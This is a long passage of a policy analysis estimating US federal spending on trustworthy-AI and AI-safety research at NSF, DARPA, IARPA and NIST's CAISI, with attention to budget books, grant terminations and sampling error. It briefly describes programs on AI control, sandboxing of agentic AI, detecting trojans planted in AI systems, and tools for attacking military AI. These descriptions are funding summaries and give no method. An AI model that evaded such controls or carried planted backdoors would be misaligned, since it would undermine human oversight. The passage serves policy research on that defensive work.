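NSF gives no amount for trustworthy AI in either chapter. The FY2026 chapter divides AI funding by directorate, but neither chapter divides it by topic. In the FY2026 chapter, NSF promises to support research on explainability, robustness and software engineering for reliable AI programs. In the next year's chapter, it lists "interpretability, control and robustness of AI-based decision-making" instead. These topics appear in long lists of foundational research alongside computer vision, robotics and new hardware.

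NSF names no program devoted to AI safety or trustworthiness in either chapter. The chapters name few grant programs at all, so the omission is only weak evidence that NSF has no successor to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF plans to keep supporting the research institutes in FY2027, but says new investments will target AI for science and the combination of AI and quantum research. It also co-runs AI Forge, whose money should be counted with the defense and standards programs. The FY2025 figures above cover only the three programs in the table, so any other trustworthiness program that NSF opened would raise them.

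### Why the result is a floor

Federal money in the named programs is a lower limit on NSF's funding for trustworthiness research, because ordinary computer-science programs also fund such work. In its fairness solicitation, for example, NSF advised applicants working mainly on differential privacy to consider its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program instead. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single person from the results of an analysis, and it clearly fits the broad definition of trustworthy AI when applied to machine learning.

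A sum of named programs would also miss research on defending AI against attacks, because Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded attacks. A researcher who wanted to protect an image classifier against altered pictures, for example, had to apply elsewhere. Adding the whole cyberspace program would overcount, because it also funds security research unrelated to AI.

The Federation read a sample of grants from the computing directorate and estimated that 10–15% of AI money went mainly to trustworthy AI. That percentage has a different denominator from the 2.5%, but the gap suggests that the named programs fund less than half of the work.

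A published sum can still be too high for the programs it covers if it includes private money or the full budgets of institutes with several aims. Private money matters most for a question about federal priorities, since NSF's AI budget does not include Amazon's contribution. Even TRAILS may spend part of its budget on education or other activities that an estimator would not count as research.

Mistaking a multi-year total for a yearly amount can cause a larger error. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and the fairness program each had a total of about $20 million. Reading both as annual budgets gives $40 million a year, or 5% of $800 million. Spread over the years in which NSF made awards, the two programs come to $16.7 million a year, or 2.1%. News reports make this mistake easy. The Engineering.com article says that the fairness program provides "annual grants between $600,000 and $1 million".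 NSF held a competition each year, but each grant was the total for a project lasting up to three years.

Planned and awarded amounts also differ. The third fairness round grew from a planned $7.6 million to as much as $9.5 million, and one round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems came to $10.9 million instead of the planned $10 million. The best numerator would use final award records, exclude private money, and count each grant once.

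### The grant terminations of 2025

NSF can also take back money after awarding it. In April 2025, it adopted new priorities and began cancelling grants that did not fit them. NSF (2025) gives three examples of affected subjects: diversity, equity and inclusion; environmental justice; and misinformation. AI safety is not one of these examples, and NSF still describes AI as a priority.

Fairness research was more exposed because it often compares how systems treat people of different races or sexes. NSF says it will still fund work on such characteristics when they are intrinsic to the research question and the work fits its priorities. Race might be intrinsic to a study of whether face recognition makes more errors for some races, but NSF would have to decide whether the study fit its priorities.

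Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) counted about 430 cancelled grants, worth around $328 million, in April. By May, the total had passed 1,700, according to *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) from AERA, an association of education researchers. As of May 21, about 800 were in NSF's education directorate and nearly 300 in its social and behavioral sciences directorate. That leaves roughly 600 for the rest of NSF, including computing, so most of the cancelled grants were outside the directorate that ran the two AI programs.

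Some of the cancelled projects were close to trustworthy AI. O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, described one on how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and others on helping people detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). These descriptions are too brief to establish whether the projects count. If the medical project used existing AI to find bias in human-written information, it would fall under application rather than fairness in the Federation's categories. The deepfake projects are more likely to count under the narrow definition, because they addressed a harmful misuse of AI.

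The reports therefore indicate that NSF cancelled at least a few grants related to trustworthiness, but they don't give a total for the subject. Nextgov/FCW's $328 million covers every field in its count, so it can't measure lost AI safety research. The same is true of the larger figure in Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*, which is about $3 billion unspent across more than 3,800 terminated or frozen NIH and NSF grants.

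The three named programs differed in their vulnerability to grant cancellations. By April 2025, researchers in the last fairness round were probably near the end of their grants, so cancelling them would have recovered little money. Projects from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had more time left. Harvard's project on generative AI is an obvious one to check, because AERA reports that nearly 200 of the cancelled grants belonged to Harvard. That makes its cancellation plausible but does not confirm it.

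An estimator could settle the matter by matching the three programs' award numbers to those published by Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks cancelled research grants. Its database also lists the expected budget and unspent money for each NSF grant. The estimator could then subtract only the unspent federal money, since subtracting each grant's full value would include money researchers had already spent.

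The comparison would also have to account for errors and reversals. According to Grant Witness, NSF's May 22, 2025 list included more than 90 grants that it had terminated after their end dates. NSF reinstated some awards after a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction on June 23, 2025. The money for any grant on the May list that NSF later restored still belongs in the numerator.

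## Adding up defense, intelligence and standards programs

Counting only NSF's named programs leaves out some large ones at other agencies. In FY2019, DARPA budgeted $36.4 million for two programs on explaining AI systems and assuring their safety. The Federation of American Scientists later estimated that all of NSF's named trustworthiness programs totaled about $20 million a year.

The costs of more recent defense programs are harder to estimate. DARPA has reorganized its budget, and it announced AI Forge, its newest program on these subjects, without giving a total cost. At NIST, a figure for all of the agency's AI work can easily be mistaken for the budget of its AI center.

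### Finding a program in DARPA's budget books

Each year DARPA explains its budget request to Congress in a justification book. The book splits the request into program elements, each element into projects, and each project into named programs, so a DARPA "project" is larger than a "program". To find the cost of Explainable AI, for example, an estimator would look up the Information and Communications Technology element, turn to its project on AI and human-machine symbiosis, and read the program's entry.

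The amounts below are all budgeted figures from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). The FY2018 column reflects later transfers, the FY2019 column includes changes Congress made, and the FY2020 column is only a request.

| | FY2018 | FY2019 | FY2020 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | $17.45 million | $18.83 million | $26.05 million |
| Assured Autonomy | $15.70 million | $17.52 million | $25.55 million |
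| Both programs | $33.15 million | $36.35 million | $51.60 million |
| Whole AI project | $69.20 million | $96.86 million | $161.17 million |
| Both programs as a share of the project | 47.9% | 37.5% | 32.0% |

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a four-year program that began in May 2017. The program's researchers developed machine-learning methods that explain their conclusions, and tested whether the explanations improved users' understanding, trust and performance. The program clearly fits the broad definition of trustworthy AI research, but it fits the narrow definition less well because DARPA mainly wanted military users to feel confident enough to deploy AI.

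DARPA's Assured Autonomy program fits both. DARPA wanted to guarantee safety properties in vehicles and other machines that learn, even in uncertain surroundings. For FY2020, it planned work on mathematical proofs of safety and on monitors that detect when conditions no longer match those in training.

The two programs' combined budget rose by 56%, but their share of the project fell from 48% to 32% because DARPA was also starting other AI programs. Neither percentage is DARPA's overall safety share, because DARPA also funded AI research outside this project, including a machine-learning program for radio systems in another project of the same element.

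### Money that is hard to see

In FY2019, Congress added $25 million to the AI project for "foundational and applied" AI, about a quarter of the project's budget. DARPA listed the addition in the budget book as a single sum, with no named programs. If all of it had gone to safety research, the safety share of the project would have been 63.3% instead of 37.5%.

Programs can also be funded from more than one budget element. DARPA paid for applied research on human-machine symbiosis from the AI project and for related basic research from a different element. It also moves programs between elements, as it did in FY2019 with a program on computer hardware for analyzing data, so anyone who follows a single element from year to year could mistake a move for a cut.

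Other relevant work may be budgeted under cybersecurity. In FY2019, DARPA budgeted $18.9 million for Brandeis, a program on sharing data while protecting privacy, and $19.0 million for software agents that could safely disable malicious programs on hijacked devices. Their combined budget was slightly larger than that of Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy, so counting both in full would double the numerator. But Brandeis concerned data sharing in general, and the software agents were meant to fight malware. The budget book does not show how much of either program was research on making AI trustworthy, which an estimator would need to know.

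Planned spending can also change from one budget book to the next. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists $9.0 million in planned FY2019 spending for Adversarial AI for RF (radio frequency), a program whose goals included protecting military AI from deception and making it safer. In the following year's book, two other programs accounted for the entire FY2019 budget of the project that was supposed to fund it. DARPA may have cancelled, renamed or moved the program, but an estimate based on the earlier book would have included $9.0 million that the later one no longer listed for it under that project.

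DARPA offices also issue broad calls for ideas that fall outside existing programs. One call, with proposals due in November 2025, covered trustworthy AI, resilient systems, cyber operations and defense against information warfare, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers approach industry for artificial intelligence (AI), secure computing, and cyber*. A contract awarded under such a call might support AI safety research without being listed under any safety program.

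### The break in FY2026

The DARPA budget element that once held Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy has a request of zero for FY2026, according to *Information & Communications Technology*, a page from HigherGov, a company that compiles federal budget and contract data. DARPA rearranged its budget that year, so the zero doesn't mean the research stopped. Some AI work is now in an element called Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics. HigherGov's page of that name lists AI alongside materials, electronics, quantum technology, cybersecurity and logistics, so the element's total can't be used to measure spending on AI or AI safety.

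The FY2026 request also includes $974.0 million for DARPA Advanced Technology Development, which Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) lists as a new start. The project makes up 56% of the $1,733.5 million program element that contains it. According to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, it pays for classified programs that the public budget documents do not describe. Some of the project's money could go to AI, and some of that to safety, but outsiders cannot estimate either amount.

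The reorganization makes it hard to extend the FY2018–FY2020 figures to the present. An estimator would have to search for each program by name across the new elements, and the search would not show whether a missing program had ended, changed its name or become classified, or whether DARPA had merged it into a larger entry.

### The main programs

The next table lists the best-known DARPA programs on trustworthy AI and one from IARPA. "Unknown" means we have not established a total, though DARPA may have published one in a later budget book.

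| Program | Purpose | Dates | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Give users reasons for an AI system's conclusions | Four years from May 2017 | Budgeted: $62.3 million for FY2018–FY2020 |
| Assured Autonomy | Guarantee the safety of machines that learn | FY2018–FY2020 or longer | Budgeted: $58.8 million for FY2018–FY2020 |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) | Defend AI against inputs designed to fool it | Solicitation in FY2019 | Unknown |
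| AI Quantified (AIQ) | Find mathematical guarantees of what AI can and can't do | Solicitation in FY2024 | Unknown |
| SABER | Develop and use tools for attacking military AI in tests | Solicitation in FY2025 | Unknown |
| CLARA | Build high-assurance AI that combines prediction with rule-based reasoning | Proposals due April 2026 | Unknown |
| AI Forge | Fund university research on interpretability, control and robustness | Announced June 2026 | Award ceiling: $1.5 million per project in the first cycle; total unknown |
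| TrojAI (IARPA) | Detect hidden attacks planted in AI systems | Mentioned by NITRD in November 2024 | Unknown |

The totals for Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy include FY2020 requests, so they are not final spending figures. The Explainable AI total also leaves out the program's first months in FY2017 and its last months in FY2021.

Spending on the newer programs can also be estimated from contract notices. In May 2025, DARPA awarded an AIQ contract to SRI International, a research organization in California. The notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), carries the number of the original AIQ solicitation. An estimator could add up the awards in every notice with that number. The total would be too low if any notices were missing, but it could also exceed actual spending, because a contract's stated value may include later phases that DARPA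 never approves.

Such a gap could arise in DARPA's CLARA program if a team misses milestones and receives less than the full value of its award. DARPA will tie payments in the two-phase program to milestones such as demonstrations and reports, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

TrojAI is the hardest of these programs to add to a federal total. NITRD's tables, the usual denominator, omit IARPA, so even a reliable figure for TrojAI would measure spending that the denominator excludes. NIST also works on the project, and its contribution would have to be handled separately to avoid double-counting money transferred between the two agencies.

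### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on June 1, 2026. They developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI systems and works with the companies that make them. The program carries out an instruction in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead research on three subjects:

- AI interpretability
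- AI control
- Adversarial robustness

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) divides these areas into 15 research challenges, which the agency intends to review every six months. Eight AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose the challenges at a workshop in January 2026. They include "Verifiable Steerability of AI Models", "Secure Sandboxing for Agentic AI" and "Resilience to Training Data Compromise".

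Most of the challenges would count under both definitions, because they concern failures or attacks that could do harm. Estimators would disagree about "Evaluation of AI Systems for Scientific Discovery", because checking whether an AI system's scientific results are correct makes those results more trustworthy but could also help developers build more capable research systems. AI Forge as a whole has a clearer safety purpose than most programs in NSF's or DARPA's AI budgets.

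DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) describes university projects costing "$750K to $3M or higher" and lasting up to one year, with "several" awards each year. The first round, however, capped each project at $1.5 million, including labor and overhead, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which runs the program's online platform.

The limit does not cover everything a project uses, because applicants had to leave computing costs out of their main budgets. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), by the program's manager at DARPA, shows AI companies providing computing power and credits for using their models. The awards would understate federal spending if DARPA buys some of these resources, but not if the companies donate them all.

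The DARPA program had no active projects in late August 2026, although 129 institutions had joined its research forum and the first call for proposals had closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. DARPA's program page lists no awards either. Awards could still be in progress, because universities that win a place must negotiate a contract before their projects begin.

Those contracts will be with Riverside Research, which runs the competition, rather than with DARPA. The government could therefore commit money to Riverside Research in one fiscal year, while the universities receive it in the next. Federal award records could list the money first as a single payment to Riverside Research and again as payments to universities, so adding up all the payments would double-count it.

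NSF co-leads the program but does not state how much it contributes. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including IARPA, the armed services and CAISI, but does not identify which of them provide money. If two agencies included the whole program in their totals, a government-wide sum would count it twice.

### Why award size does not fix a yearly total

DARPA has published a range for the size of an award but no number of awards. A yearly total needs both:

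**yearly total = number of awards × average award**

The word "several" is very imprecise, so the table shows the total for three possible numbers of awards, using DARPA's published range and the cap from the first round.

| Awards per year | At $750,000 each | At $1.5 million each | At $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.25 million | $4.5 million | $9 million |
| 8 | $6 million | $12 million | $24 million |
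| 20 | $15 million | $30 million | $60 million |

The largest total is about 27 times the smallest. Twenty awards may be more than "several" implies, but even exactly three awards could total anywhere from $2.25 million to $9 million. Projects could also exceed $3 million in later rounds, since DARPA wrote "or higher".

The program's rules don't narrow the range of possible spending much. Each university could submit only one proposal in the first round, so the 129 participating institutions could have requested up to $193.5 million in total. DARPA always intended to fund only some of the proposals, so neither that total nor the number of institutions in the forum indicates how much the agency will spend.

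New calls should come about every six months, so awards from the program's first year could fall in two fiscal years. Suppose DARPA makes four awards of $1.5 million in September 2026 and four more the following March. The awards would total $12 million, but half of the money would belong to FY2026 and half to FY2027. A report that the program had "awarded $12 million in its first year" would be correct, but $12 million would not be the total for either fiscal year.

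The FY2027 budget might show how much money AI Forge would get, but the Pentagon's summary table is unlikely to. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published in April by the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), is part of a series that lists research money by program element. A single program such as AI Forge would normally have its own amount only in DARPA's justification book. DARPA could have included one there, since the AI Action Plan had called for the program nine months earlier, but it might have used a different name or put the money in a broader entry. For now, AI Forge's FY2027 budget should be counted as unknown.

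### NIST's AI money and CAISI's part of it

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. DARPA and NSF used the newer name throughout their 2026 announcements of AI Forge. The federal switch to "Super Intelligence" may lead to another name, so it helps to trace the center's money by its place in NIST as well as by its name.

Secondary accounts have put the center's budget at both $55 million and $6 million. The larger amount most likely covers AI work across NIST, and the smaller one something closer to the center's own budget. NIST does a good deal of AI work that doesn't depend on the center, including its risk management framework, its part in TrojAI and its contributions to the National AI Research Institutes. Neither reading is certain without the text that set the amount.

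An estimator can check by following the money through three kinds of documents:

- **The appropriations act** sets a total for each of NIST's main accounts. These totals cover far more than AI.
- **The explanatory statement**, which congressional negotiators publish with the act, may direct part of an account to AI or to a particular center. "No less than" sets a minimum, while "up to" sets a maximum that the agency doesn't have to reach.
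- **NIST's later budget requests** may show what the agency actually provided.

The estimator would have to repeat this for each year from FY2024 on. FY2025 needs particular care because Congress largely extended the previous year's funding. Such laws usually come without detailed new instructions, so NIST may have had more freedom to decide how much the center received. Using the FY2024 amount for FY2025 would therefore be an assumption.

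If the likely reading is right, calling all $55 million "the AI safety center's budget" would overstate the center's funding about ninefold. Calling it "federal AI safety research" would also be wrong, because the agency-wide amount would include standards, measurement and general AI work with other aims.

The center's old name makes the mistake easier because a writer could reasonably describe any money linked to a "safety" institute as safety funding. Under the new name, a search for "AI safety" could miss the same staff doing the same tests. Neither name shows how much of the budget pays for research.

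### Separating research from testing

Even an accurate figure for CAISI would have to be split between research and other work, with only the research counted in the numerator. Inventing a better way to find dangerous weaknesses in an AI model is research, but running an existing test on a new model is a service. Writing a standard may involve some research, but it also involves meetings, drafting and getting companies and agencies to agree.

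All of this work may make AI safer, but the denominator is money for research and development. Counting routine testing in the numerator would make the share too high unless the denominator also included routine testing of other AI systems. The best approach is to report testing and standards as separate amounts next to the research share. An estimate of the government's total effort on AI safety could include all three.

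The same problem affects defense programs. The Pentagon's main research account covers "research, development, test and evaluation", so not everything in it is necessarily research. DARPA's *SABER* calls for building tools to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems and using those tools in tests. Building them would count as research or development, but using them on a particular ground vehicle or aircraft would be closer to testing. The test results might still lead to better tools.

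AIQ is easier to classify than SABER because it aims to develop new mathematical methods for measuring what AI can do and when it will fail. Such methods could later support routine tests, but developing them is research. All of AIQ's funding could therefore probably be counted in the numerator, while dividing SABER's would require reading its contracts one by one.

### Battlefield reliability and public safety

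Almost all of this defense work has a military purpose, and estimators disagree about whether that should exclude it from an AI safety total. There is a good case for including it. AI Forge will directly fund work on interpretability, control and robustness, which are central to AI safety research. DARPA's *AI Forge*, which sets out the research challenges, lists "maintaining meaningful human control" over more capable future systems among the program's aims. The results should also reach people outside the military, because the program expects universities to share their work under permissive open-source licenses. Hospitals, for example, could also use a method for finding out why an AI agent took a harmful action.

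DARPA also argues that companies will neglect these problems because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. If so, AI Forge will support safety research that companies would not have paid for. But DARPA is justifying its own program, and companies also have commercial reasons to make AI systems secure and controllable.

The argument against counting the work is that reliability in a military setting can mean something different from public safety. DARPA presents the challenges as a response to AI's growing role in "warfighting functions", and it wants some controls to work without reducing mission performance. Suppose researchers make a drone better at recognizing its target when an enemy interferes with its camera. The drone might be less likely to strike civilians by mistake, but it would also be a more effective weapon, and it would endanger people even when it worked as intended.

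NIST's list of characteristics doesn't resolve this, since the better drone would be more reliable and harder to attack but would still endanger people. The project would probably count as robustness research under the broad definition. The narrow definition would include work to avoid striking the wrong people but not work to avoid missing the target.

A military motive alone is a poor reason to exclude a program. DARPA intends AIQ for military use, but it also wants to reduce the chance and consequences of AI failures, and a mathematical guarantee would be useful in many civilian systems. The case for public benefit is weaker for SABER because it focuses on particular kinds of battlefield equipment. A sensible estimate would include AIQ and AI Forge, show SABER separately, and give the total with and without military programs. Readers who care only about public safety could then use the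 lower figure.

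## Reading grants one by one

NSF publishes a title and a short abstract for each award, so an estimator can also read them one by one and add up the money by each project's main aim. The Federation of American Scientists did this for a sample of awards from FY2018 to FY2022 and estimated that 10–15% of the computing directorate's AI money went to projects mainly about trustworthy AI.

That range is probably closer to the truth than the 2.5% for named programs. But it depends on a small sample and on one organization's reading of the abstracts, and it covers no awards after September 2022.

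### How the Federation sorted the grants

The Federation started with NSF's online award search, limited it to the computing directorate, and entered nine terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "natural language processing", "reinforcement learning", the abbreviations of those four, and "computer vision". The search returned about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year, many of them unrelated to AI. The Federation accepted this because it could discard irrelevant grants later but could not recover any that the search missed. It believed it had found nearly all of the directorate's AI grants, but the search may have missed abstracts that used only "deep learning" or "neural network", which were not among its terms.

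Next, the Federation gave every grant a random number and kept the 100 grants with the lowest numbers from each year, or 500 out of about 5,000. It then read each grant's title and abstract and assigned the grant a main research direction.

| Category | Example of a grant that belongs there | Share of AI money by main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Training data that teach a vision model dependable patterns instead of coincidental ones | About 6% |
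| Interpretability | Finding which features of a résumé change its score in a ranking algorithm | About 2% |
| Fairness | Ways to train racial or gender bias out of a model | About 2% |
| Privacy | An algorithm that lets a model learn without private data | Rose from under 1% to 5% or more |
| Capabilities or applications (two separate categories) | A model that sets a record on a vision benchmark | The remaining 85–90% |
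| Other | Any grant that does not focus on AI | Left out of the total |

The fairness category covers only the behavior of AI models. Many abstracts described plans to involve researchers from underrepresented groups, and the Federation did not count those plans as fairness research.

The Federation gave some grants a second or third research direction. For example, a project might develop a method that scores better on a benchmark and is easier to interpret. The Federation would list its main direction as capabilities and its second as interpretability, so the grant would not count toward the 10–15%. When the Federation included every project with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI, the share rose to about 18% over the five years.

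The Federation gives two versions of the increase in privacy research's share of AI funding. In the article's summary, the share rises from 0.1% to about 5%. In the body, it rises from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022. The starting figures are compatible, but the article does not explain why the final ones conflict.

### How far chance could move the result

The Federation sampled 100 grants from each year but discarded those that did not concern AI, so each year's estimate is based on fewer than 100 grants. Its article does not report how many remained. If 60 remained each year and the true share for trustworthy AI was 12.5%, the middle of the Federation's range, the sample would contain seven or eight trustworthy AI grants. Finding one more or one fewer would change the estimated share by 1.7 percentage points.

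The standard formula for a 95% margin of error is:

**margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of AI grants)**

With a share of 12.5% and 60 grants a year, the margin of error is 8.4 points, so one year's result could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. Pooling all five years gives 300 grants and reduces the margin to 3.7 points, for a range of about 9% to 16%. The next table shows how the margin changes with the assumed number of grants. The Federation's article links to a list of the sampled grants and their categories, and the number of AI grants in that list should replace the assumed 60.

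| AI grants in each sample of 100 | Margin for one year | Margin for five years pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±10.2 points | ±4.6 points |
| 60 | ±8.4 points | ±3.7 points |
| 80 | ±7.2 points | ±3.2 points |

Two refinements change these margins slightly. The formula assumes that the sample is a very small share of all the grants, but the Federation read about a tenth of those its search returned, which makes each margin about 5% smaller. The formula is also crude when the sample contains only seven or eight relevant grants. The Wilson interval, which handles small counts better, gives a range of about 6% to 23% for a single year.

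The Federation chose 100 grants a year because it could sort that many by hand, and it did not expect massive shifts in the results if it read 20% or 30% of the grants instead of 10%. That may be true of the five-year average, but for a single year, reading 30% would have cut the margin of error from about 8 percentage points to about 4.

### Large grants make the margin wider

These margins are calculated as if every grant were the same size, but the Federation estimated shares of money. A few very large awards can make up most of the money, and a random sample may miss them.

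TRAILS, the trustworthy AI institute, shows how large the effect can be. It began in May 2023, after the study's period, with an award that TRAILS (2025) puts at $20 million from NSF and NIST. Suppose a sample contains 60 AI grants of $500,000 each, and 12.5% of the money goes to trustworthy AI. Replacing one ordinary grant with a $20 million trustworthiness award would raise the share to about 48%. A sample of one grant in ten would miss that award nine times out of ten, so most samples would underestimate the share and a few would greatly overestimate it.

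As a rule of thumb for less extreme cases, the margin grows by a factor of about 1.4 if the standard deviation of grant sizes equals the average size and size is unrelated to topic. The one-year margin would then be about 12 points and the five-year margin about 5, which makes the pooled range roughly 7% to 18%. Someone making the estimate could avoid much of this error by reading all of the largest grants and sampling only the smaller ones.

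### Why "no trend" is a weak finding

The Federation saw no trend in the total, but with samples this small it could easily have missed one. Even if all grants were the same size, a steady change would have to reach about 11 percentage points over the five years to stand out clearly from chance, so the yearly figures would probably have shown no clear trend even if trustworthy AI's share had doubled from 8% to 16%.

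The reported stability is weak evidence that the share stayed constant. If the true share had been 12.5% every year, chance alone would typically spread five yearly estimates across about 10 percentage points. Estimates mostly between 10% and 15% are therefore compatible with a constant share, but also with a moderate rise or fall.

The growth in privacy research is less impressive than it looks because it may rest on only a few grants. In a sample of 60 AI grants, a share of 0.1% is probably one award much smaller than the average, while 5% or 6% is three or four awards of average size. Suppose the sample had one privacy grant in 2018 and four in 2022. If the true share had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

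There is still some reason to think the growth in privacy research was real, because the Federation saw it begin around FY2020, so the evidence doesn't rest only on the first and last years. But the growth is hard to reconcile with the Federation's other results. If privacy gained about five points while the total showed no trend, the other three areas should have lost about as much between them. The Federation instead found no trend in robustness or fairness and described interpretability as roughly flat. Small samples could easily produce this inconsistency.

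### What an abstract can show

Even a count of every grant would depend on whether abstracts describe the research accurately. The Federation sorted projects by their stated goals and acknowledged that it could miss aims that appear only in the full application. Such omissions make the estimated share too low.

Applicants also have reasons to overstate popular aims. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites earlier work that linked promotional language in funding applications to success in winning money. The government's 2016 and 2019 plans for AI research made trustworthiness a goal, so researchers who applied during the study's period had reason to mention it. NSF's new priorities since April 2025 may have the opposite effect on fairness. A researcher might now describe fairness work as improving accuracy across groups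 of users, and a repeat of the study could miss it.

Language models add another complication. They make it easy to insert a plausible sentence about robustness or transparency, which weakens a stated secondary aim as evidence of what a team will do. Researchers have begun to study how widely applicants use them:

- Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, examined 221,425 funded abstracts from NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, for wording that language models tend to overuse.
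- *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) covers all NSF and NIH award abstracts from 2021 to 2025, along with every proposal to those agencies from two large US universities. The proposals are especially useful because they include rejected ones, which outsiders rarely see.

The Federation's sample largely avoids this problem because FY2022 ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any update covering later years would have to deal with it.

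### One organization's judgment

The Federation warned that its method "heavily relies upon individual judgments", and its article does not report how often two readers agreed on a grant. A test on research papers suggests how often readers might disagree. Staff at Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publications, labeled 2,806 papers as relevant or irrelevant to AI safety, and other Georgetown researchers labeled 256 of them again without seeing the first labels. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time, even though both groups worked from a written definition. ETO chose many of the papers because they seemed likely to involve safety, so they may have been harder to sort than a random set of AI grants.

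When a category is small, misreading the same percentage of grants inside and outside it overstates its share. In the example with 60 AI grants, about 7.5 concern trustworthy AI and 52.5 do not. A reader who gets 5% of each group wrong would, on average, miss 0.4 trustworthy AI grants and wrongly add 2.6 others. The measured share would be about 16% instead of 12.5%. A strict reader could instead understate the share by rejecting many borderline grants, so the Federation's estimate could be too high or too low.

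### What the percentages leave out

The robustness and safety category, at about 6%, covers more than AI safety research in the narrow sense. It consists largely of work on unfamiliar conditions and hostile inputs, so it would include a grant to help a photo-sorting program cope with pictures from a new camera, even if the program's failures harmed nobody. The narrow share of the directorate's AI money is therefore likely to be below 8%, the total for robustness and interpretability together. It could be higher, because the Federation had no category for misuse and so probably counted a project to detect deepfakes as an application.

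The Federation also had no separate category for assurance. Research on testing AI systems or keeping them under human control would have counted toward the trustworthy total only if it fit under robustness and safety or interpretability. The article gives no number for such grants. Some of this research has become more important since the study's period. The Federation urged NSF to pay special attention to large, general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

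The results also apply only to the computing directorate, which had 54% of NSF's AI money in the FY2024 plan. If 10–15% of its AI money went to trustworthy AI and the other directorates funded none, the share for NSF as a whole would be 5–8%. The share would be 10–15% only if the other directorates devoted as large a portion of their AI money to the subject as computing did. That seems unlikely, since biologists and physicists mostly use AI to study biology and physics. The results are even weaker evidence about the Energy Department or DARPA.

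### Letting software read the grants

Software could classify every award, which would remove the sampling error. Researchers have used it to find AI projects in federal databases, but the studies below do not separate out safety or trustworthiness, so they mainly help estimate the denominator, total federal AI research funding.

The simplest method is a keyword search. Yamashita and colleagues (2021) built a list of key terms and applied it to 13 funding databases. Their paper, *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects*, was written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Using the paper's data, the technology policy think tank ITIF (2021) reported that combined AI funding at NIH and NSF grew from $100 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2019.

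A keyword list would work less well for safety, because words such as "robust", "safe" and "bias" also have ordinary meanings in statistics and engineering. A project on "robust estimation", for example, may have nothing to do with making AI dependable.

Keyword searches can also count spending on things other than research. Brookings (2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI, but many of them may be for products or services. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates US public investment in AI at about $20.4 billion in contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. Because this total includes contracts, it is a poor denominator for calculating a share of research money.

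Language models can go further by classifying projects according to what they do with AI. Nananukul and Kejriwal used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify 58,746 NIH projects from FY2025 based on their titles, abstracts and subject terms. The prompt limited the AI label to projects that developed or applied AI in a substantive way. The model labeled 9,363 projects, or 15.9%, as AI. In a second pass, it recorded each project's purpose, methods, data and medical field.

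Nananukul and Kejriwal's results show how much the counting rule can change a total. The average AI project received $675,129, so all 9,363 together received about $6.3 billion. That exceeds the $4.2 billion that NITRD estimates for AI R&D across the whole government in FY2025, probably because they counted the full cost of any project in which AI played a substantive part, while NITRD asks agencies for only the AI portion of projects outside the AI category. Dividing a safety total that uses the first rule by an AI total that uses the second would give a share that was far too high.

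The study also shows why automated labels need checking. The model first put 41.5% of the AI projects under "Other" for disease area, and the researchers reduced this to 17.7% by revising the categories. They do not report testing the model's labels against those of human readers.

Labels can mislead in other ways. The model identified 536 AI projects on health disparities, but some may apply AI rather than study fairness.

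### A label NSF already uses

NSF has itself come close to measuring this share. Its *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy* describes a tool in the computing directorate that sorts proposals by budget area. "Artificial Intelligence" and "Trustworthy AI" are separate areas, and a proposal can belong to more than one. The directorate trained the tool on proposals from earlier years already labeled this way and tested it on proposals held back from training. The tool was still in development when NSF updated the page in December 2025.

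The older labels may be more useful than the tool. If they cover most proposals, NSF could match them to the grants it awarded and calculate trustworthy AI's share of the directorate's AI money without rereading any proposals. NSF would still have to publish its rule for assigning the label, because outsiders cannot tell whether "Trustworthy AI" covers the same work as the Federation's four areas.

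For new proposals, the answer would also depend on a threshold. The tool estimates the probability that a proposal belongs to each area, and staff choose how high the probability must be for the proposal to count. Suppose 100 proposals each have a 30% chance of concerning trustworthy AI. None would count at a threshold of 50%, but all would at 25%. Adding the probabilities instead gives 30, which is the best estimate if they are accurate.

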